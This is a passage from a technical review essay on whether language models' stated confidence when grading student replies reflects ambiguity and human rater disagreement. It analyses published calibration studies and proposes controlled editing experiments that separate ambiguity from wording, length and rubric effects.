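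Seo and colleagues compared this baseline with predictors that used LLaMA's hidden state, the long list of numbers inside the model as it is about to write its answer. The hidden state contains information about the question as well as about what the model knows. To estimate the model-specific part, they subtracted one AUROC from the other:

$$A_{\text{model}} \approx A_{\text{hidden state}} - A_{\text{text}}$$

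On the original ParaRel questions, predicting errors from the hidden state scored 0.8876 and predicting them from the text scored 0.8261, a difference of 0.0615. On new topics, the scores were 0.7034 and 0.5755, a difference of 0.1279. The hidden state predicted errors less well on new topics, but its advantage over the text roughly doubled. Seo and colleagues conclude that the predictor uses more of the model-specific information when the shortcuts are weaker.

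That conclusion assumes that the contributions of text and model add up. They can't literally add up, because a useless predictor has an AUROC of 0.5, and two of them would sum to a perfect score of 1. The difference makes sense only as a gain over the text baseline, and that gain shrinks as the baseline approaches 1.

We can see how much this matters by assuming instead that the text signal and the model signal are independent and follow bell curves. Convert each AUROC to a value $z$, the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area below it. The squares of these values then add:

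$$z_{\text{hidden state}}^2 = z_{\text{text}}^2 + z_{\text{model}}^2$$

For the original ParaRel questions, the two known values are 1.21 and 0.94, so $z_{\text{model}}$ is 0.77. A signal of that strength would have an AUROC of 0.78 by itself. For the new topics, the same calculation gives 0.69. By this calculation, the model-specific part shrank for the new topics, whereas by subtraction it doubled.

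Independence is also doubtful. Suppose LLaMA is weak in history and its hidden state encodes that weakness. The text baseline can learn that history questions usually end in errors, so the subtraction attributes this knowledge entirely to the text. The opposite error is also possible. A small encoder may miss a subtle feature of the question that a larger model detects, and the subtraction would then count that feature as knowledge about the model.

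### Adapting the baseline to stated confidence

Seo and colleagues designed the subtraction for hidden states. They write that it does not apply directly to a confidence score, because a single number can't contain a detailed description of a question. They therefore give no model-specific estimate for predictors that use only confidence.

A single number can still depend on the topic, as in the geometry example, and their own results with token-probability confidence suggest that it sometimes does. They averaged the probabilities of the most likely first tokens of LLaMA-3-8B's answer. On ParaRel, this average predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.71 on the original questions and 0.60 on the new topics. When they told the model to answer in one word, the AUROCs were 0.69 and 0.73. The one-word version did slightly better on new topics than the hidden state, which reached 0.70. How well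 a confidence score predicts correctness on unfamiliar topics can therefore depend on the prompt. Nobody has run this comparison with stated confidence.

The encoder can still be useful if we change what it predicts. For each decision in Burleigh's grading data, a researcher could give the encoder the conversation and the line of the rubric. The researcher would train one small predictor to predict the grading model's stated confidence and another to predict whether the three raters split. Both would make predictions only for decisions outside their training data. The researcher would then correlate the variation in confidence and in rater splits that the predictions leave unexplained, as in a partial correlation.

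If the text predicts rater splits but not stated confidence, it contains signs of disagreement that the model's confidence doesn't reflect. Yadav's study of online comments came close to this result, since a regression on words and word pairs found disputed comments better than the models' probabilities did. If the text predicts confidence but not splits, confidence follows features that don't divide raters, and those features can't explain the correlation.

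If an encoder can predict both the model's stated confidence and human disagreement from the text, the correlation that remains after controlling for those predictions is more informative than the raw one. Something in the text can account for the whole correlation if it disappears, but if it persists, the model's stated confidence contains information about human disagreement that the encoder missed.

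Even if the correlation disappeared, the model could still be responding to ambiguity. Seo and colleagues wanted to measure what LLaMA knows, which can't be determined from the question's text. But ambiguity is a property of the text, or of the text together with the rubric. An encoder that groups texts by meaning may place vague replies near one another and so learn that raters disagree about them. Accurate prediction from the text alone would show only that the model needs no private knowledge of its own limits to produce the correlation.

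Simpler baselines can help separate these possibilities. A researcher could start with the name of the problem and the rubric line, then add length, then individual words, and finally use the encoder. If the problem and rubric line predict nearly as well as everything else, the model's stated confidence may be little more than an average for each kind of item. If only the encoder predicts well, the explanation must involve the meaning of the reply or combinations of words.

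The researcher should also test the predictors on a problem absent from their training data, as Seo and colleagues did with topics. Burleigh's data contain 213 split decisions across four problems, so holding out one problem would leave only about 50 of them for testing. An AUROC of 0.70 would then have a margin of error of about ±0.08, too wide to rank baselines that perform similarly.

### How well text predicts disagreement

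Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) have already run the half of this test that concerns raters, for offensive language. In *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, they used another small Sentence-BERT model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, to predict how much people's ratings of a comment would vary. The rank correlation between predicted and actual variance was at most 0.39 for offensive language, 0.45 for hate speech and 0.31 for toxicity.

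These correlations probably understate how much the text determines the variance in ratings. The hate-speech comments had about 11 ratings each and items in the other datasets had four or five, and a variance calculated from so few ratings is noisy. The number of ratings may not explain why hate speech was the most predictable, because the datasets also differ in other ways.

In one of Zhang and Çöltekin's examples, a comment condemns men who call their girlfriends by two insulting names, and repeats the names. Three annotators rated it inoffensive and two rated it offensive. Zhang and Çöltekin suggest that some annotators react to the words and others to the writer's intent. If a model's confidence fell whenever an insult appeared in a friendly sentence, it would match this disagreement, but it is debatable whether that would count as detecting ambiguity or reacting to vocabulary.

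The predictor was much worse at finding comments that polarised people. Zhang and Çöltekin measured polarisation on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that half the annotators chose the low end and half the high end. For comments that scored close to 1, the predictor typically gave about 0.4. Such comments were rare in the training data. Ratings also depend on the annotators' politics and experience, which no method, including a language model, can detect from the comment's text alone.

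### Mixed labels among similar answers

Most grading datasets have only one label per answer, so they don't show where raters disagree. In *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) instead estimated ambiguity from similar answers. They reasoned that an answer is probably ambiguous if similar answers are sometimes marked correct and sometimes incorrect.

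They took 4,562 answers from SciEntsBank, a collection of students' answers to science questions, and set aside a tenth to build the estimate. They encoded those answers with all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and sorted them into clusters of similar texts. For each cluster they calculated the entropy of the labels:

$$H = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Here $p$ is the share of answers in the cluster that graders marked correct. The entropy ranges from 0 to 1 and is 0.47 when nine out of ten labels match. Each remaining answer received the entropy of the nearest cluster.

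The model gpt-oss-20b graded the answers. Cong and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether each grade was correct from the model's stated confidence, its token-probability confidence, its agreement across samples and the length of the student's answer. Adding the cluster entropy lowered the Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, from 0.172 to 0.138. Stated confidence alone scored 0.194. The model graded 70.4% of all the answers correctly, and about 90% of those that remained after the 40% with the lowest combined confidence were removed.

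The entropy therefore added information that the model's own confidence measures did not capture. It is less clear whether that information concerns ambiguity. The clustering does not take the question into account, so "it gets brighter" could be correct for one question about a light bulb and wrong for another. Both answers would fall in the same cluster and give it mixed labels, although neither is ambiguous in context. Encoders can also place a sentence close to its negation, so a cluster can have mixed labels because it contains answers with opposite meanings.

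Mixed labels among neighbours also differ from disagreement between raters about the same answer. To connect the two, a researcher could cluster answers to one question under one rubric line, collect several ratings for each answer, and check whether raters disagree more often in the mixed clusters. Comparing stated confidence between mixed and uniform clusters would then be a fairer test of whether it tracks ambiguity. Cong and colleagues measured how well confidence predicts correct grades, which doesn't answer that question.

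### One answer and three effects of a rubric

In graded conversations, the model and the raters usually read the same rubric, which can connect their judgments in three ways. Suppose the rubric line is "explains that corresponding sides of similar triangles are in the same ratio" and a student writes, "The big triangle is just the small one blown up, so if this side doubles, the others sort of double too."

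She uses few of the rubric's words, so neither the model nor the raters can score her reply just by matching words. It is also unclear from the rubric whether one case, doubling, is enough to "explain" the general rule. Her reply is partly right, so it would fall near the middle of the 0 to 4 scale, where raters can differ in both directions. Any of these could lead the raters to disagree and the model to state 70% confidence instead of 90%.

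Existing results offer only indirect evidence about which of these matters most. Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues tested whether features of the rubric, the question and the response changed how closely a model's confidence followed its accuracy. For stated confidence, response features often had a significant effect and rubric features never did. But rubric features vary only between rubric items, and RiceChem, their set of chemistry answers, has only 27 items, so a moderate effect would be easy to miss. They also didn't change any rubric. And a rubric could lower both confidence and accuracy without changing how closely one follows the other.

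Several studies vary the rubric. *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026), for example, compares grades for 1,200 student responses and finds that a structured rubric improved every model's agreement with human graders. But no published grading study appears to vary the rubric and report how the model's stated confidence changes.

### Replies that repeat the rubric

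A student who writes "in similar triangles, corresponding sides have the same ratio" uses all six main words in the rubric line. The student in the example uses two, "side" and "triangle". Raters will probably mark the reply that uses all six "met" at once, and a model may do so with high confidence. If replies that share few words with the rubric take more interpretation, word overlap alone can make the model's confidence and the raters' agreement rise and fall together.

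A student may have copied a phrase from the chatbot's question, so high overlap doesn't prove understanding. A measure of overlap should therefore count only the student's words and mark which of them the chatbot used first.

To test this explanation, a researcher can paraphrase the answer without the rubric's terms. The complete reply might become "matching edges of triangles with the same shape grow or shrink by the same factor". New raters who have not read the original should then grade the paraphrase. If they still agree but the model's stated confidence falls, the model was relying on the rubric's vocabulary. If the raters also begin to disagree, either overlap with the rubric affects people too or the paraphrase is less clear than the original. A second paraphrase that keeps the rubric's terms and changes other words would show whether any rewriting has the same effect.

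The opposite edit needs more care. If the researcher replaces the student's remark about doubling with "the sides are in the same ratio", the reply gains a general rule that she never stated, so it becomes a better answer as well as a closer match to the rubric. Changing "the others" to "the corresponding sides" adds rubric words but changes the content much less.

*Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-72B on SciEntsBank and found that replacing words with synonyms could change its grades. An effect on stated confidence is therefore plausible, but the study measured confidence by consensus and did not ask the model for a number. Burleigh's prompt told the models to accept synonyms for the rubric's terms, which may have reduced the effect of word overlap but does not rule it out.

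### The same unclear clause

The word "explains" in the rubric could divide the raters and lower the model's confidence even if everyone understands the student's reply perfectly. The ambiguity would then be in the rubric, but the model's confidence would still be tracking real ambiguity in the item, because the reply and the rubric together support two grades.

However, a model might lower its confidence on every reply it grades against an unclear criterion, even "I don't know", which fails under any meaning of "explains". The model would then have recognised that the criterion is unclear, but not which replies are hard to grade because of it.

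Changing the model's rubric, while keeping the raters' rubric and labels the same, would test this. One version could state that a single worked case counts as an explanation. If the model's confidence then rises on replies like the student's, but not on clear ones, the unclear clause was probably lowering it. A reworded version with the same meaning would control for the new wording. A version with only the criterion's title would show how much of the confidence gap between split and unanimous items remains without detailed rules. That gap is the measure to compare across versions, because removing the rules may lower confidence everywhere.

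*Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) used this design to study agreement between human and model scores. The human scores came from existing datasets and were based on the original rubrics, and only the models received edited ones. For essays, the full edit added context and three example essays and asked about each criterion separately. On one essay task, Kendall's τ between GPT-4o's and humans' word-choice scores rose from 0.452, when GPT-4o graded each criterion separately with the original rubric, to 0.554 with the full edit. For Llama-3.1-70B, it fell from 0.547 to 0.507.

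The human scores were the same in both conditions, so the change came entirely from the models' instructions. GPT-4o agreed more closely with the human raters when it was given a rubric they had not used, so close agreement does not require identical wording. But the edits added examples and did not specifically clarify contested clauses. Huynh and colleagues calculated each model score as an average of the possible scores, weighted by their token probabilities. The same probabilities could show whether the edits also made the models more certain, although this would measure token-probability confidence rather than stated confidence.

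An experiment in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* comes closer to withholding the rubric. The human coders always had the full instructions, while seven open models labelled the texts under 64 prompts, one for each way of including or omitting six components. Including the classification rules raised average agreement with the coders by only about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models agreed with people almost as well without the rules, so a shared reading of them can't be the main reason for the agreement across all texts.

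The instructions mattered more on the contested texts. The researchers measured how much each model's labels varied across the 64 prompts, on a scale from 0 to 0.5. In the studies with higher human agreement, GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.041 on texts the coders agreed on and 0.165 on texts they disagreed on. Five other models showed the same pattern, but Mistral-7B did not. The pattern may arise because the label of a contested text depends on how the reader understands the rule. A simpler explanation could also account for it: the model is nearly undecided between two labels, so almost any change in the prompt can change its answer.

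### Scores in the middle of the scale

On a scale from 0 to 4, a rater can score a 2 too high or too low, but can only score a 4 too low. Suppose each of three raters has a 20% chance of scoring one point too low and a 20% chance of scoring one point too high, wherever the scale allows it. All three will give the same score to 52% of answers that deserve a 4, but to only 23% of those that deserve a 2. A model that states 90% confidence at the ends of the scale and 75% in the middle will then be less confident where raters disagree more often, even if it can't tell middling answers apart.

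Tang, Ambrose and Cheng (2026), in *Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses*, found this pattern of agreement in physics exams. Four instructors and GPT-4o scored 20 handwritten answers. The model agreed with the instructors most closely on strong and weak answers, and less on middling ones, which often contained partial or ambiguous reasoning. Middling answers may therefore be harder to judge for reasons unrelated to the shape of the scale.

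Tang and colleagues got more consistent scores with a checklist that gave points for specific steps than with a rubric that rated each skill across the whole answer. But they used the two rubrics on different sets of ten answers, so differences between the sets may explain some of the improvement. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* reports that agreement was strong for two-way grading and weaker with finer rubrics. The two results are compatible if a checklist makes each decision more specific, while a finer scale gives graders more neighbouring scores to choose from.

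Comparing answers within one score level removes the effect of the scale. If all the answers deserve a 2 and stated confidence is still lower on those that divide raters, their middle score can't fully explain the difference. If the difference disappears, the model may only have recognised that partial answers are harder to grade. But the comparison may also have removed real ambiguity, since an answer can receive a middle score because it supports both a high and a low one.

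The researcher needs to estimate an answer's quality level separately from the ratings that define a split, for example with scores from another group of raters. If one rater gives 0 and another gives 4, their average is 2, so a strongly disputed answer looks middling only because of the averaging. The problem is worse with three raters and a binary rubric. Every split then averages one-third or two-thirds and every unanimous decision averages 0 or 1, so no level contains both split and unanimous answers.

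Burleigh's only labels are "met" and "not met", but some students come closer to meeting a criterion than others. Where a conversation was graded on more than one criterion, the number of other criteria the student met could serve as a rough measure of quality. A study could then compare split and unanimous decisions among students who met a similar number of other criteria, separately for each verdict the model gave.

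## Experiments that change ambiguity and wording separately

Suppose a rubric line is "identifies angle A as the larger angle", and a student writes, "Angle A is next to angle B, and it is larger." The word "it" could mean either angle. If a researcher replaces "it" with "A", the answer becomes clear, while its topic, length and nearly all of its vocabulary stay the same. If a model then states 90% confidence instead of 80%, the difference must come from that one word or from random variation in the model's output.

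Editing a conversation changes only the feature under test. Comparing two different conversations can't guarantee this, even with statistical controls, which can miss a feature or remove part of ambiguity's own effect. Editing also makes small effects easier to detect, because each item is compared with its own original version, so differences in difficulty between items cancel out.

### Four versions of each reply

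To separate ambiguity from length, a researcher can write four versions of each reply: clear or ambiguous, and short or long. The long versions might add "I did this one after lunch and drew the angles with a blue pen", which has no bearing on the grade. Suppose that a model's average stated confidence comes out as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90 | 80 |
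| Ambiguous | 88 | 78 |

This model's stated confidence responds to ambiguity, but length affects it five times as much. Confidence is 2 points lower for ambiguous replies than for clear ones and 10 points lower for long replies than for short ones, and neither effect depends on the other.

Without the edits, the same model could look much more sensitive to ambiguity. Suppose that in ordinary data 20% of clear replies and 80% of ambiguous ones are long. Average confidence would be 88 on the clear replies and 80 on the ambiguous ones, but ambiguity would account for only 2 points of that 8-point gap. Claude Haiku shows a gap of about the same size between unanimous and split decisions in Burleigh's grading data.

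The effect of ambiguity may depend on reply length. If confidence on the long ambiguous replies were 70 instead of 78, ambiguity would lower confidence by 2 points in short replies and 10 in long ones. The average effect of 6 points would match neither, so a study should report confidence for all four cells.

A study should report how many confidence scores changed, as well as the average change. Because models use few confidence values, a 2-point average drop may mean that one score in five fell by 10 points and the others didn't move. Some scores will also change when a model grades the same text twice, so grading the unedited replies again shows how many changes to expect by chance.

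### Why people must judge every version

The person who writes an ambiguous reply is a poor judge of whether others will find it ambiguous. Angle A is the subject of the student's sentence, so most readers may assume that "it" means A. If all the raters do, a model that stays confident has not missed an ambiguity that people see. Raters need to check the padding too, because a sentence about a blue pen may distract them or make them wonder whether the student was serious.

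Suppose raters split on 5% of the clear short replies, 8% of the clear long ones, 40% of the ambiguous short ones and 43% of the ambiguous long ones. Ambiguity then raises the rate of splits by 35 points, and length raises it by 3. The invented model's confidence, however, falls mostly with length.

Each rater should see only one version of a reply, because someone who has read "A is larger" will remember it when grading "it is larger". Each version also needs more than three raters.

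No published study appears to have collected both stated confidence and human ratings for all four combinations of ambiguity and wording. Existing experiments change either the wording or the ambiguity, and most don't measure how much people disagree.

### Rewording the instructions and the answer

If stated confidence tracks ambiguity, it should stay the same when only the wording of a prompt changes. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) tested this for ten confidence measures, including stated confidence, on 11 models from the Mistral, Llama, Qwen, OLMo and GPT-4o families. They asked each factual question with ten versions of the instructions, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question", and compared confidence only across versions that led to equivalent answers.

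The robustness score is 1 minus the average standard deviation of confidence across the versions. Stated confidence scored 0.99 on SciQ, a set of science questions, and 0.98 on PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works. Stated confidence therefore typically varied by only one or two points out of 100.

A model that always stated the same confidence would get a perfect score on this test, so Xia and colleagues also sampled ten answers to each question and measured how confidence responded to their content. Stated confidence was almost identical for answers that meant the same thing. But a different answer changed it only slightly more than a rewording did, by 3 points more on SciQ and 7 points more on PopQA. P(True), the probability that a model assigns to its answer being true, was much more sensitive, with differences of 18 points on SciQ and 25 on PopQA.

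A confidence score can look useful without responding to the answer at all. Xia and colleagues showed this in a simulation where each question had a difficulty between 0 and 1, and the chance of a right answer was 1 minus that difficulty. A score based only on difficulty had almost no calibration error and an AUROC of 0.83 for correctness, even though it gave right and wrong answers to the same question the same confidence. Stated confidence that works like this could also track human disagreement across questions, if the same kinds of question are hard for people and models.

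Stability scores can miss side effects of rewording. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) tested small open models on five benchmarks with five versions of each prompt. Their main analysis of stated confidence used five models with three to eight billion parameters and asked for a confidence number in a follow-up message. On MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, the models answered 16% to 29% of questions correctly, but their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 points higher than their accuracy. Asking for a percentage instead of a decimal changed this gap by less than 10 points for four of the five models.

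With one paraphrase, however, Mistral-7B gave a readable number in only 0.2% of its replies on SST-2, a dataset of film-review snippets. If such failures are more common on hard items, the average confidence in the remaining replies will be too high. An editing study should therefore compare only pairs in which the model gave a number for both versions, and report how many pairs it excluded.

Karmakar and Chatterjee also found that an edit people would hardly notice can change a model's accuracy. Moving the labelling instruction away from the text lowered accuracy by 6 to 47 points on two tasks with short texts. They suggest that the move may make it unclear whether the task is to classify the text or continue it, though they did not test this. If stated confidence fell after such an edit, the drop might correctly reflect a higher chance of error. Experiments should therefore report accuracy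 even when an edit preserves the meaning.

*How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* (2026) tested three wordings of the confidence question on two small models that answer questions about images. The wording changed the models' average confidence, but confidence did not follow accuracy under any of the wordings as the images became murkier. In a study of ambiguity, the difference in confidence between the clear and ambiguous versions under each wording is therefore more informative than the average level.

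### Asking before the answer, and asking in character

The timing of the confidence question can matter far more than its wording. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, gave GPT-4o 100 questions in groups from SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions. The model's average confidence was 78% when it answered the questions and estimated how many it had got right, but 25% when it only estimated how many it could answer and gave its answers separately. Its accuracy was 36% in both conditions.

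On 100 easier questions from Natural Questions, the same change lowered confidence only from 78% to 75%, with accuracy at 74%, so the effect of timing depended strongly on the questions. Burleigh asked for confidence after the model had written a reason and a grade. If writing a reason for a grade raises a model's confidence in it, the gap between clear and ambiguous replies might be larger when the model is asked for its confidence first. Running the four versions in both orders could test this.

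Xu and colleagues then varied the persona the model was told to adopt. They gave Llama-3-70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o physics, chemistry and biology questions at high-school, college and expert level. Each model answered as an expert, a layman or a randomly chosen person, and separately estimated how many of ten questions it could answer correctly. All three models stated more confidence as an expert and less as a layman, while their accuracy stayed about the same.

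Telling a model to act as a layman partly asks it to be less confident, so a lower estimate may show that it is following the instruction. But a layman would also get more questions wrong, and the models lowered their estimates without doing so. Some of the variation in stated confidence can therefore come from what a model associates with a kind of person.

Demographic personas had a similar effect in two of the models. Xu and colleagues varied gender, race and age separately. Llama-3-70B and Claude 3 Sonnet underestimated their accuracy in every role. They did so more when playing a woman than a man, and more when playing someone aged 18–24 or 55 and over than someone aged in between. GPT-4o showed little difference. The results for race are harder to use because the paper describes Asian personas as more confident than others in one place and as underconfident in another.

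In graded conversations, the student would have the persona, not the model. A name, a dialect or a mention of school year might still affect the grading model's confidence, but these experiments didn't test that. A researcher could test this by changing only the student's name and having people grade both versions. If the model's confidence changed but the raters' agreement did not, the name would be affecting confidence for reasons unrelated to ambiguity.

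### The same questions in English and 16 African languages

Translation changes almost every word of a question but is meant to preserve its meaning. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) compared English with 16 African languages on AfriMMLU, which has 500 professionally translated exam questions per language. Seven models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Aya families stated a confidence with each answer. The AUROC of stated confidence for predicting correctness averaged 0.71 in English and 0.54, close to chance, in the African languages.

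The models were also only about half as accurate in the African languages. Confidence tends to separate right from wrong answers less well on hard questions, even in English, so the gap might reflect question difficulty rather than how models express confidence in each language. Grimbly adjusted for this in two ways.

In one experiment, Grimbly selected English questions from the hardest down until accuracy on them matched accuracy on the African ones. The gap in AUROC for stated confidence then fell from 0.17 to 0.03.

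The other adjustment compared the languages on questions of similar difficulty. The English versions of the questions come from MMLU, a widely used exam set, and up to 5,226 models on a public leaderboard had already answered them. Grimbly measured each question's difficulty by the share of these models that got it wrong, sorted the questions by difficulty into ten equal groups and compared the languages within each group. None of the seven tested models was used to measure difficulty. Most or all of the gap in stated confidence remained.

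"Equal difficulty" therefore means equal difficulty in English. Within almost every group, the models were still less accurate in the African languages. Across questions, accuracy in English correlated only 0.35 with accuracy in the African languages, so a question that is easy in English can be hard in translation. As Grimbly acknowledges, the remaining gap could come from weaker confidence or from questions that are harder for the model to understand.

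The calibration results do show that confidence fell too little. On African-language questions where both methods gave a usable answer, the calibration error was 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for token-probability confidence. In English, the two errors were about equal. The models answered well under half of the African-language questions correctly, so an error of 0.561 must come mostly from confidence that was too high.

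Translating a question can change its ambiguity as well as its wording. A sentence that is clear in English because it contains "she" can become ambiguous in Swahili, which uses one pronoun for both sexes. Speakers of each language would have to rate the ambiguity of the translated questions to show that it hadn't changed, and AfriMMLU has no such ratings.

### Removing the information that makes a question clear

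Studies of ambiguous questions often measure something other than stated confidence. For example, *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses AmbigQA, a collection of ambiguous factual questions, but measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning.

*Why Don't You Know?* comes closer, because it includes a stated probability and matched pairs of clear and ambiguous questions. GPT-5 drafted the ambiguous versions by removing a detail such as a name or a year. Annotators then checked that no reading was clearly more likely than the others. They edited 218 of the 592 drafts and rejected another 26, which suggests that good ambiguous questions are hard to write.

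The researchers had each model answer the questions, then showed it each answer and asked for the probability that the answer was correct. They reported AUROCs instead of average confidence, both for the clear questions alone and for the clear and ambiguous questions together. They counted any definite answer to an ambiguous question as wrong. For GPT-4.1, adding the ambiguous questions lowered the AUROC from 0.921 to 0.662.

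From these scores we can estimate how well stated confidence separated clear questions from ambiguous ones. GPT-4.1 made 28 errors on the clear questions and gave a definite answer to all 539 ambiguous ones. The combined AUROC is a weighted average over both groups, so if $A$ is the AUROC for right answers to clear questions against answers to ambiguous questions,

$$0.662=\frac{28\times0.921+539\times A}{567}$$

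and $A$ is about 0.65. The same calculation for the other models gives:

| Model | Right against wrong answers, clear questions | Right answers to clear questions against answers to ambiguous ones (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.92 | 0.65 |

All five models tended to state lower confidence on ambiguous questions than on clear ones they had answered correctly. The paper attributes lower uncertainty to missing context, but that comparison is with clear questions the models got wrong. If GPT-4.1's 28 wrong answers were included among the clear questions, the AUROC would be between 0.61 and 0.67, so its stated confidence was a real but weak sign of ambiguity.

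Length is an unlikely explanation, because the questions had at most about 25 words and the answers were similarly long in both versions. The model's own chance of error is a more likely one. Without the missing detail, a model is less likely to give the answer the questioner wants, so its confidence should also fall if it tracks only the chance of being right. In all five models, confidence separated right answers from ordinary errors better than it separated them from answers to ambiguous questions. GPT-4.1 was much better at identifying questions it couldn't answer than questions with several answers.

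The models almost never pointed out the missing detail. Llama-3.1-8B asked for clarification on 3.5% of the ambiguous questions, Qwen2.5-14B on 0.7%, and the other three never did. However, the prompt discouraged this by requiring a short answer with no explanation.

*Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin et al., 2026) used a less restrictive prompt that asked for an accurate and concise answer. Five open models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, received 142 factual questions with and without the main subject. When the subject was missing, the models asked for clarification or declined to answer 33.7% of the time. When they did answer, only 5.7% of the answers mentioned the missing context or an assumption about it.

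Sadi and colleagues recorded whether answers contained hedges such as "I think", rather than asking for a confidence number. Their percentages imply that about 14% of answers to complete questions and 22% of answers to incomplete ones contained a hedge. Among wrong answers alone, the share rose from 22.3% to 27.3%, a difference that could be due to chance.

These figures probably understate how often the models detected the ambiguity, because the comparison left out replies that asked which person was meant instead of answering. The remaining answers come disproportionately from questions where the model either missed the ambiguity or judged that it could guess the person. A study of stated confidence has the same problem if it excludes replies without a grade. Requiring a grade in every reply, with a separate field for reporting missing information, would keep those items in the data.

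### A warning about uncertainty and a missing answer

Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, made two different changes to 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams. In one, they added a note about uncertainty without changing the question. The strongest note warned that the information might be insufficient for a certain diagnosis and told the model to answer cautiously if unsure. In the other, they removed the correct option and put "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer" in its place. Average stated confidence, in percent, was:

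| Model | Original question | Strongest note | Correct option removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9 | 79.8 | 69.1 |
| GPT-4o | 90.9 | 89.5 | 86.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 90.1 | 86.0 | 87.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 90.8 | 89.5 | 97.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 98.7 | 97.1 | 99.8 |

Tahermazandarani and colleagues are too harsh in treating the small effect of the note as a failure to recognise uncertainty. The question still contained all its original information, and accuracy barely changed. A model that ignored a misleading warning would produce the same results. For GPT-5, removing the correct option had about ten times the effect of the note, so its confidence responded much more to a real change in the problem than to words about uncertainty.

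Removing the right answer from the list doesn't make a question ambiguous, though, because the question still has one right answer. The replacement option may be wrong too, since the question could contain enough information to work out the missing answer. The averages also include replies in which the model chose the replacement, where high confidence would be reasonable by the study's own scoring. GPT-4o chose it 38% of the time and GPT-5 19%, so differences between their averages partly reflect how often each model chose it.

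### Clarifying an item usually adds words

Most edits that change ambiguity also change length. For example, Sadi and colleagues use a question about Geronimo's tribe. Without his name, it becomes "Of which tribe was this chief?" and shrinks from ten words to six.

In *Mind the Ambiguity*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite medical questions to make them vague, for example by removing clinical details or replacing them with broader descriptions. Human reviewers checked the new questions, with over 95% agreement that they kept the topic, were ambiguous and read naturally. A question that has lost clinical details is usually shorter and has fewer technical terms, and either change could affect confidence, although Liu and colleagues describe each original and its rewrite as differing only in ambiguity.

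The same problem occurs in very simple items. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) uses a puzzle in which a stamp is hidden in a yellow, white or black case. The stamp is "not in the white case and not in the black case" in the certain version, and "not in the black case" in the uncertain version. The model rates from 1 to 5 how confident it is about whether the stamp is in the yellow case. The certain version is six words longer, so a model that became more confident with longer text would appear to have understood the clue.

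A third version can separate the effect of the extra words from the effect of the information they add. It might state that the stamp is "not in the green case and not in the black case", although the room has no green case. This version has as many words as the certain version but only as much information as the uncertain one. If confidence rises as much with the green case as with the white one, the extra words explain the rise. If it rises only with the white case, the model has used the information.

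Differences in length can hide or exaggerate the effect of ambiguity, depending on the material. In these puzzles and questions, the ambiguous version is shorter, so if a model is less confident on long text, some of the effect will be hidden. In tutoring conversations, ambiguous replies lead to more questions and longer text, so the same tendency would exaggerate the effect. Irrelevant padding helps in both cases, but it should resemble the rest of the text, because an odd sentence can itself lower confidence, just as a placebo turn can seem to contain a hint.

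Changing only one word, as in the reply about angle A, avoids the problem and is better where possible. But it only works for ambiguities that a single word can resolve, so a study of vague or incomplete explanations will still need padding.

### When confidence does not change

If people disagree far more often on the ambiguous versions but a model's stated confidence stays the same, the model may be insensitive to ambiguity, or its confidence scale may be too coarse to show a response. For example, a model that states 95% whenever it assigns an answer a high probability will still state 95% if ambiguity lowers that probability slightly.

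A more drastic edit can help tell these apart. The researcher could delete the student's answer and leave only a remark that she has looked at both angles, so that nobody could tell which one she thinks is larger. The model could still reasonably be confident in grading the line "not met", because the student hasn't identified angle A. The researcher should therefore ask the model which angle the student chose, and its confidence in its answer should fall sharply. If it doesn't, the scale is useless for this model, and the model's failure to respond to milder ambiguity tells us little.

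Mistral-7B seems to fail even this kind of test. It answered only half of the original medical questions correctly, yet its average confidence was 98.7%, and that confidence rose when the correct option was removed. GPT-5's confidence fell by 12 points, so finding no change in its confidence after a milder edit would be more informative than finding none in Mistral-7B's.

A model can also choose one reading of a text without noticing the other. *QuestBench* (2025) mixed reasoning problems that each lacked one necessary fact with complete versions, and told models to answer "not sure" when something was missing. Most models had difficulty telling the incomplete problems from the complete ones, especially in planning. High confidence on an ambiguous reply may result from the same weakness.

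A researcher can check whether the model recognises the ambiguity by asking it to list the possible meanings of the student's sentence and grade each one. This should be done in a separate conversation, because asking about other meanings could itself lower the model's stated confidence. If the model lists only one meaning, it probably missed the ambiguity. If it lists both, it can recognise the ambiguity when asked, but its stated confidence didn't reflect it.

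The two readings must also lead to different grades. If the rubric only requires the student to compare the angles, "it is larger" is enough whichever angle she meant. A model that identified both readings should then remain confident, and so should the raters.

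## What the confidence signal inside the model contains

Editing a text shows which changes affect a model's stated confidence, but not how the model computes the number. With open models, researchers can examine and alter that computation.

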